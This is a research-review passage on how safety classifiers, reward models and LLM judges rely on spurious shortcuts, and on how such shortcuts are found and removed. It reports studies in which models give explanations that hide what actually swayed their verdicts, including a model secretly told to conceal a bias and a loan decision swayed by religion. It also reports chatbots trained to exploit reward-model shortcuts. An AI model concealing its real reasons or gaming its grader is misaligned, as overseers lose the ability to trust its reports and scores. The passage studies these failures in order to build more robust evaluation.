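The table also shows how much each property affects the flag rate. Adding the phrase raises the rate by 56 percentage points, both for unsafe answers (from 40% to 96%) and for safe ones (from 4% to 60%). Going from safe to unsafe raises it by 36 points, with or without the phrase, so this grader responds to harmfulness, but less than it does to the phrase.

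A feature is hard to test when one of the cells has few examples, and hardest to test when a cell is empty. Out of 1,000 unsafe answers in the usual test set, only 100 lack the phrase, so the 40% estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If every unsafe answer contained the phrase, that cell would be empty, and someone would have to write or find unsafe answers without it.

The four rates also don't prove that the phrase itself causes the flags, because the unsafe answers that contain it may be more blatantly harmful than those that don't. Deleting the phrase from those answers would help separate the two explanations. If the flag rate fell from 96% to 40%, the phrase would account for the whole difference. If it fell only to 80%, the phrase would account for 16 points and other differences between the answers for the remaining 40.

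### Searching for features nobody suspects

All the targeted tests start with a feature that the grader is suspected of relying on. The easiest way to find one is to train a simple classifier on surface features and look at which ones it weights most heavily. Noël's word-counting classifier for test-awareness prompts is an example.

But counting single words misses a lot. Ravuru and Srivastava tried it on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, which also records mentions of eight groups, such as religions and genders. The ten words most associated with a label were all insults. In their own method, a language model read unlabelled comments and wrote possible patterns as small programs. They could run these programs on thousands of comments to see which patterns predicted the label. This recovered six of the eight groups, missing only "male" and "female".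 Counterfactual edits showed that the toxicity classifiers used these patterns.

The search also found derogatory language, which is relevant to whether a comment is toxic. So a feature is not necessarily a shortcut just because it predicts the label and the grader uses it.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same search on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and found that apologetic refusals in the safety section predicted the label perfectly. A reward model could therefore pass that section by recognising apologies, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant warned, though Ravuru and Srivastava did not run one to see whether it does. In the section on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical checks. That section may have no surface shortcut, or it may have one that a short program can't express.

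Researchers can also give a language model two sets of texts, such as the answers a grader scored highly and the ones it scored poorly, and ask it to describe how they differ. The model will probably find something to say about any two sets, so the descriptions need testing. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) gives a second model one description and one new text at a time, without revealing which set the text came from. The second model uses the description to score how likely the text is to belong to each set. The method keeps a description only if these scores separate the sets better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tried.

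Several projects have used language models to find graders' biases. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose biases and refine them over several rounds. This method recovered biases that researchers already knew about, and also found that the reward model Skywork-V2-8B gave higher scores to answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for another reward model's scores on only 50 pairs of answers and discarded the explanations that failed a counterfactual check. Six candidate biases remained, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and quantified uncertainty. Quantified uncertainty may not be a real bias, because it often makes an answer better.

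The best way to check a search method is to plant a feature and see whether the method finds it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) did this for a method that looks for hidden influences on a language model's decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. The model reads a document, reasons about it and gives a verdict, much as a prompted judge does, although these verdicts aren't safety grades. A second language model reads about 30 of the documents and suggests features that might matter. For each feature, the method creates pairs of documents, one with more of the feature and one with less, and counts how often the verdict flips in each direction. It reports a feature only if the flips go mainly one way and the written reasoning rarely cites the feature as a factor.

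To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain features and to keep this out of its reasoning. The method found the bias in 34 of 40 cases and got its direction right in all 34. In 40 other cases, the model was told to state its bias openly, and the method correctly listed none of these biases as hidden. The 85% detection rate is encouraging, but a bias written into the instructions may well be stronger and easier to name than one learned in training. The method also can't test for a bias that the second model never thinks of.

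A quality check removed 42% of the candidate features because the edited documents also differed in ways other than the intended feature. Some odd edits still got through, including a loan application from a Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. A model could react to that unusual combination instead of the religion.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can search for features with a sparse autoencoder instead of asking a language model to guess. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as mentions of dogs. Researchers can then count how often each feature occurs in two sets of texts and look at the largest differences.

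Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a sparse autoencoder with about 61,500 labelled features from the activations of a Llama model. In one test they hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder recovered the planted combinations. A language model that read all 1,000 texts found them in only some runs, depending on the order of the texts. That inconsistency is a serious weakness when looking for shortcuts, because a feature that gives away the label may occur in only a small part of the data.

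Jiang and colleagues also compared sets of texts with known differences, such as film descriptions from different genres. A language model rated how well the top five features matched the known difference, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The average rating was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for answers written in different tones. Some matches were indirect. For example, one top feature for answers in an "organized" tone was about transitions between questions and answers in educational material, which a researcher would still have to interpret.

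Movva and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to seven human preference datasets of the kind developers use to train reward models. They trained each autoencoder on the difference between the two answers in a pair, with 32 features per dataset. They then estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length. On LMArena, where the public votes on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points. The method also found the well-known preference for structured formatting.

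One dataset included the annotators' written reasons, which could be compared with the features. A language model judged that 60.4% of these reasons matched at least one of the roughly four features active for that pair. Four inactive features chosen at random matched 33.3% of the time, so the method found real information, but a good part of the agreement would have occurred by chance.

In that dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 points less often. Most of the annotators described themselves as centre or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism seems an unlikely reason. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, the answers appeared to lose because sustainability had nothing to do with what the user had asked. A reward model trained on these votes might still learn to penalise the topic even in answers to questions about the environment. Movva and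 colleagues stress that their features are only correlated with people's choices, but a reward model can learn a correlation that doesn't reflect the reason for a choice.

These autoencoders describe the data. *SAFER* (2025) trains one on the internal activations of a reward model for safety, which comes closer to what the grader computes. It then tests the features it finds by using them to choose which training pairs to corrupt or clean. Without such a test, finding a feature in the activations doesn't show that the grader relies on it. For example, removing the suspected shortcuts from Fomin's probes hardly affected their performance.

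### What a judge's explanation can establish

Reading a prompted judge's explanation of its verdict seems like an easy way to find out what influenced it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these explanations mention influences that researchers planted. Six judges chose the better answer in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of responses to creative writing prompts.

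Marioriyad and colleagues put a made-up label for each answer after the answers. The labels gave the year an answer was written (1950 or 2025), its source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown), or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The researchers then swapped the two labels and left everything else the same. They measured how much more often the judge chose the first answer when it had one label than when it had the other, and how often the judge's explanations mentioned the label.

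The table gives the results for creative writing. The first number in each cell is the shift in percentage points towards the label at the top. The number in brackets is the share of explanations that mentioned the label.

| Judge | Written in 2025, not 1950 | Written by a human, not a language model | Educated author, not uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) |
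| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story 71 points more often when the label dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, but none of its explanations mentioned the dates. None of the judges mentioned gender either, and gender labels shifted their choices by only a few points, in no consistent direction. A feature that a judge's explanations never mention may therefore have a huge effect on its choices or almost none.

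A grader's explanations can also mention features that barely affect its choices. On the factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma in 25%, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted Qwen3's choices by only 3 points and Gemma's by 0. Qwen3 mentioned the dates only somewhat more often, in 57% of its explanations, but they shifted its choices by 32 points, so the explanations alone wouldn't reveal which of the two labels mattered.

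Some details of the setup make the judges look a little worse than they are. The instructions asked them to explain briefly why the chosen answer was better, not to list everything that had influenced their choice, and the required format put the explanation after the verdict. Some of the labels were also arguably relevant. It can be reasonable to trust a recent answer to a scientific question more than one from 1950, or an expert's answer more than an unknown author's, though this argument is much weaker for short stories.

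The size of the effect is also slightly unclear. Marioriyad and colleagues at one point define it as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but their tables give the net shift towards one label. The tables may understate how many verdicts changed, since ten changes in each direction would give a net shift of zero. With only 100 pairs, shifts of a few points could also be due to chance.

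Models trained to reason at length before they answer are somewhat better at disclosing what influenced them. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention most planted cues more often than chance would explain. But DeepSeek R1 acknowledged one of the cues only 25% of the time, and an instruction to include all relevant factors in the reasoning didn't significantly help. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models that favoured certain activities when they were supposed to choose at random rarely disclosed this, and usually described the choice as random or as their best attempt at randomness.

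Explanations can still suggest which features to test. If a judge writes that one author seems better educated, it is worth swapping the education labels to see whether the verdict changes. *BiasScope* (2026) uses explanations this way systematically. It has a judge elaborate on its mistaken verdicts and a second model read the elaborations for signs of bias, then tests the suspected biases with altered answers. This method could easily miss a bias that never appears in the judge's writing.

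An explanation can't establish whether a feature affected the verdict, whether it mentions the feature or leaves it out. Only comparing verdicts can do that. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore check the written reasoning mainly in the pairs where the verdict flipped. In one pair, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped.

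## How can a shortcut be removed from a trained grader, and what does removal cost?

Developers can make a grader less sensitive to a shortcut they have identified by changing the training data, changing what the grader learns from it, or editing the trained grader. Accuracy on standard tests often falls slightly as a result. A larger risk is that the grader, or a chatbot trained against it, starts to use a different shortcut. Most of the experiments used reward models, so the results may not apply to classifiers of harmful text.

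### Changing the training data

The most direct repair is to collect harmful and harmless examples in the same way. If the same people write both kinds in the same format, the label cannot be predicted from the format. Grommelt and colleagues did something similar for image detectors by matching the images' compression and size.

New data can be expensive, so developers may reweight the data they have. Suppose a marker phrase appears in half of the safe examples but in 900 of 1,000 unsafe ones. The developer can weight each of the 900 by 5/9 and each of the other 100 by 5. Both groups then have a total weight of 500, so the phrase no longer predicts the label.

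The grader now depends heavily on 100 examples. The effective sample size measures this cost. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900\,(5/9)^2 + 100\cdot 5^2} = 360$$

If 990 of the unsafe examples contained the phrase, the effective sample size would fall to about 40. If all 1,000 did, reweighting could not lower the share below 100%, because there would be no examples without the phrase to give extra weight to.

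If every harmful example contains the phrase, the developer could still discard every safe example that lacks it. The phrase would then appear in all the training data and predict nothing. But the grader would not have been trained on text without the phrase, so its scores for such text would depend on how it generalised. If no safe example contains the phrase, this option is also unavailable, and separating the phrase from harmfulness requires new examples or an outside assumption about which of the two matters. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticises an earlier definition of spurious correlation for leaving out cases like this, where the correlation is perfect.

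Balancing the training data may not be enough to remove a shortcut. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) describes an earlier attempt to fix toxicity classifiers by adding comments until each identity term, such as "gay", appeared in as many toxic as non-toxic comments. This helped, but later research found that models trained on balanced data could still be sensitive to the unwanted feature.

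### Training on counterfactual pairs

The counterfactual pairs used to test graders can also train them. After *RewardExplainer* finds a bias, such as a preference for redundant elaboration, it adds that feature to the worse answer in a pair with a rewrite meant to leave the content unchanged. Fine-tuning then teaches the reward model to prefer the better answer anyway. Because the added feature always appears in the worse answer, the reward model could learn to penalise it even where it does no harm.

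*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports the effect of fine-tuning reward models on counterfactual pairs for three biases at once. The mismatch between the models' preferences and people's fell by 3.6% for length, 15.1% for jargon and 17.9% for vagueness. Average scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell by about 0.9%.

These methods need a list of suspected shortcuts, and *DynaCF* (2026) points out the same limitation in many earlier repairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid this limitation with Crome, a method that starts from the features that should matter.

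1. A language model lists attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse and change as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
3. The method takes pairs of answers and places them under an unrelated question. Neither answer is now relevant, so the correct label is a tie. The reward model learns to ignore whatever else differs between them, including length.

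The third step resembles TRAIL's constraining sets, because both use examples that differ only in ways that shouldn't affect the score. This step suits a helpfulness grader better than a harm grader. Instructions for making a bomb are dangerous even in reply to a question about gardening, so a tie label could teach a harm grader to overlook them.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. They trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the models ranked correctly when they were given both answers together.

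| Base model | Training | All categories | Safety | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Ordinary | 81.2 | 77.5 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | RRM | 82.5 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Crome | 87.8 | 87.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 78.2 | 74.0 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RRM | 82.0 | 75.3 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Crome | 83.2 | 82.2 | 61.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 53.8 | 42.0 | 33.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RRM | 66.2 | 47.6 | 43.8 |
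| Gemma-2-2B | Crome | 70.7 | 55.1 | 50.0 |

Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with reward models that score one answer at a time. Crome had higher safety and average scores than RRM in all six comparisons, but it scored lower on hard chat questions in three of them.

reWordBench tests for shortcuts more directly by altering RewardBench examples in ways that should not change the ranking, such as paraphrasing answers or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% compared with the unaltered benchmark, only slightly less than RRM's 21.5%. Much of Crome's advantage on altered text therefore came from its higher accuracy on the unaltered benchmark.

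Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several chatbot answers. On WildGuardTest, a safety test, harmful requests succeeded less often when Crome picked the answer, and the chatbot refused harmless requests about as often as before.

Lin and colleagues proved that data alone cannot identify a shortcut, and their proof applies to Crome. The extra assumption Crome needs comes from the language model that lists the attributes. If that model listed a confident tone as a sign of quality, Crome would teach the reward model to prefer that tone.

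### Separate scores for length and quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model to produce two scores, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of the two scores has to predict which answer people preferred. An extra term in the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, pushes the scores apart:

$$|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})| - \rho(r_L, \text{length})$$

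Here r_Q is the quality score, r_L is the length score, and ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The term is smallest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another term keeps the two scores from depending on the same direction in the network's activations. The developers then throw away the length score and train the chatbot on the quality score alone.

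After this change, the overall rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But accuracy differed greatly depending on which answer was longer.

| Reward model | People preferred the longer answer | People preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When people preferred the shorter answer, the repaired model still agreed with them less than half the time. Its scores no longer correlated with length overall, but it must have kept relying on something that tends to go with length, such as extra detail.

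Chen and colleagues also trained chatbots on the new scores. GPT-4 compared these chatbots' answers with the original chatbot's, using prompts from a different dataset. At most answer lengths, chatbots trained with ODIN did better than chatbots trained on an ordinary reward model, even when a length penalty was added to the ordinary model's scores. A small group of student raters also preferred the ODIN chatbots when comparing chatbots whose answers had similar average lengths. The chatbots did about as well as before on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

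Other penalties meant to stop a model from learning a shortcut can fail completely. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) reports cases in which the model's predictions stayed almost perfectly correlated with the shortcut and its performance on test data dropped.

### Erasing a feature from the activations

If a developer cannot retrain a grader, they can edit the activations it uses. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to do this that guarantees a particular kind of erasure. Let X be an example's activations, and let Z be 1 if the example has the unwanted feature and 0 if it does not. The edited activations must satisfy

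$$\text{Cov}(X_i, Z) = 0 \quad \text{for every activation } i$$

For a yes-or-no feature, this is equivalent to requiring that examples with and without the feature have the same average activations.

Once both groups have the same average activations, a linear classifier, such as a simple probe, can do no better on cross-entropy or any other convex loss than giving every example the same output. A linear classifier's output is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so both groups also have the same average output. With a convex loss, each group's average loss is at least the loss from giving every member that average output.

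Many edits would satisfy this condition, including setting every activation to zero. LEACE makes the edit with the smallest average squared change to the activations. It transforms the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, removes any directions correlated with Z, and then reverses the transformation. For a yes-or-no feature, this removes at most one direction.

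The guarantee covers only the loss of linear classifiers. Suppose there is only one activation, and it equals 0 for every example without a marker phrase. Among examples with the phrase, it equals 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. Both groups average 0, so no linear classifier can lower its cross-entropy by using the activation. But a nonlinear classifier that checks whether the activation is 0 can detect the phrase every time. The raw activation is also higher for an example with the phrase than for one without it 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about rankings.

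A reward model's later layers compute nonlinear functions, so they could recover an erased feature. Belrose and colleagues suggest repeating the erasure at every layer, but they suspect that blocking all nonlinear recovery without destroying useful information is impossible in general, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

In a test on short biographies, a classifier predicted each person's profession from a language model's activations. Using LEACE to remove gender from the activations lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also reduced the typical gap between how often the classifier recognised women's and men's professions from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also widened the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the reduction.

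One likely reason is that LEACE equalises the average activations for all women and all men, but not within each profession. The averages for female and male nurses can still differ, and a retrained classifier can use that difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses this kind of leak and sets a separate condition for each class. In a safety grader, a marker phrase could similarly remain detectable among unsafe answers after erasure.

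Erasure can't fix a grader if every harmful training example has the marker and every harmless one lacks it. Equalising the average activations of marked and unmarked examples then also equalises those of harmful and harmless examples, so no linear probe could learn to detect harm from them. A related method, SPLINCE, preserves the activations' covariance with the task label, but it can't do so when that label is identical to the feature being erased.

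### Editing reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues removed biases from finished reward models with a simpler edit. For length, they took the difference in average activations between long and short correct answers to the same mathematics questions, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction p. They then changed each set of activations h to

$$h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

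where α is the strength of the edit, and 1 removes the whole component along p. They computed the reward from the edited activations.

The researchers first tested the edit on RewardBench 2, which covers many subjects besides mathematics, and average accuracy across five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. They then had the models choose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics questions. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of chosen answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On general requests, the edit improved a length-adjusted quality score for four of the five models, but for this test the researchers built a new direction from similar requests. A direction built from mathematics answers may not work as well elsewhere.

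Other recent methods also avoid retraining. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* identifies neurons that correlate strongly with five shortcut features and replaces their activations with median values. It reports no loss of performance on its benchmarks. *SteerRM* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, partly to avoid the expense of additional training.

### When removal lowers accuracy

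A successful repair should often lower accuracy on the old test set. The grader in the earlier example, which relied partly on a marker phrase, had a balanced accuracy of 90.4% on the usual test set but 68% when the phrase was equally common in safe and unsafe answers. A repaired grader that ignored the phrase and scored 68% on every test set would score about 22 points lower on the usual test, but it would beat the original wherever the phrase was more common in safe answers.

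The loss is more serious when the feature carries real information. Fein and colleagues tested this by adding a statement of low, medium or high confidence to answers. A good reward model should prefer high confidence when the answer is correct and low confidence when it is wrong. They measured the correlation between the confidence each model preferred and whether the model had picked the right answer, then removed the confidence directions at different strengths.

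| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for one model and cut it by more than half for the other. A developer therefore needs labelled examples both to find the direction and to choose how strongly to remove it.

A preference for agreeing with the user was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

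A repair can also overcorrect. Several reward models trained to avoid a length bias chose a short wrong answer over the correct one more often when the correct answer was long than when it was short.

Khani and Liang show that removing a shortcut can lower accuracy even when the shortcut adds no information. In one of their examples, the right answer is 2a + 2b, where a and b are the real features, and the shortcut s equals a + kb for some constant k. The only training data point has a = 1 and b = 0, so s is 1 and the right answer is 2. Many rules fit this data point, but training tends to pick the one with the smallest weights.

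Without the shortcut, that rule is 2a, which ignores b. With it, the rule is a + s, which equals 2a + kb. If k is 2, the model with the shortcut is correct. If k is −2, it gets the sign of b's effect wrong and is less accurate than the model without it. Removing the shortcut can therefore help or hurt, depending on how the shortcut relates to real features that the training data barely covers. Khani and Liang found that removal also lowered average accuracy in their experiments, but a method that used additional unlabelled data avoided most of this loss.

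### Moving to another shortcut

Khani and Liang also prove that removing one shortcut can make a model more sensitive to others. They observed this in a classifier that predicted whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing lipstick. Removing hair colour as a cue made the classifier less robust to changes in whether the person wore earrings.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested whether a similar shift happens when a language model trains against a repaired reward. They trained a small Llama model using a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token as the reward, with three penalty strengths and four runs of each. The table compares no penalty with the strongest penalty.

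| Measurement after training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC for telling right from wrong answers by stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended and did not change accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have called the repair a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes in both.

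Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the model had exploited the reward model's preference for confidence instead of its preference for length. This is plausible because cutting hedges makes an answer both shorter and more confident. But confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out the facts, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

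### How to test a repair

Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test set cannot always distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts reliance to another shortcut or removes useful information. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, repair and test data but start from different chatbots. All scores on the test data are identical across the four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. After training, however, the repair succeeds cleanly in one case, improves quality but increases another bias in a second, and lowers quality in the other two. The proof does not show how common such cases are.

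*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates how reward changes with length across many answers and subtracts the trend. On general requests, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But this figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas a reward model picking the best answer to one prompt compares only answers to that prompt. Within prompts, four of the five models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of those the bias was stronger than the original one. On mathematics questions, one model's choices became 3.6 points less accurate.

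Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on repairing biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to confirm that a repair had succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, either in the published results or in the re-evaluation. Twelve others showed better results after optimisation but did not measure changes in a full set of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure quality after optimisation.

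A repaired grader should therefore pass three tests.

1. **Fresh data.** Test it on labelled examples from sources that played no part in the repair. They should include safe and unsafe examples both with and without the removed feature.
2. **Other features.** Use counterfactual pairs to test features that the repair did not target, especially ones that tend to accompany the removed feature. After a repair for length, these would include confidence, formatting and agreement with the user.
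3. **Optimisation.** Train one copy of a chatbot against the original grader and another against the repaired one, or use each grader to pick the best of many answers. Compare the true quality of the results, judged by people or exact checks, and measure how the other features changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating this with at least two different starting models.

None of these experiments removed a known shortcut from a classifier of harmful text and then trained a chatbot against the repaired classifier. The third test can matter even for a classifier that developers use only to measure safety. If they measure 50 versions of a chatbot and release the one with the lowest rate of flagged answers, they are also optimising against the classifier, and may select the version that best exploits its remaining shortcuts.
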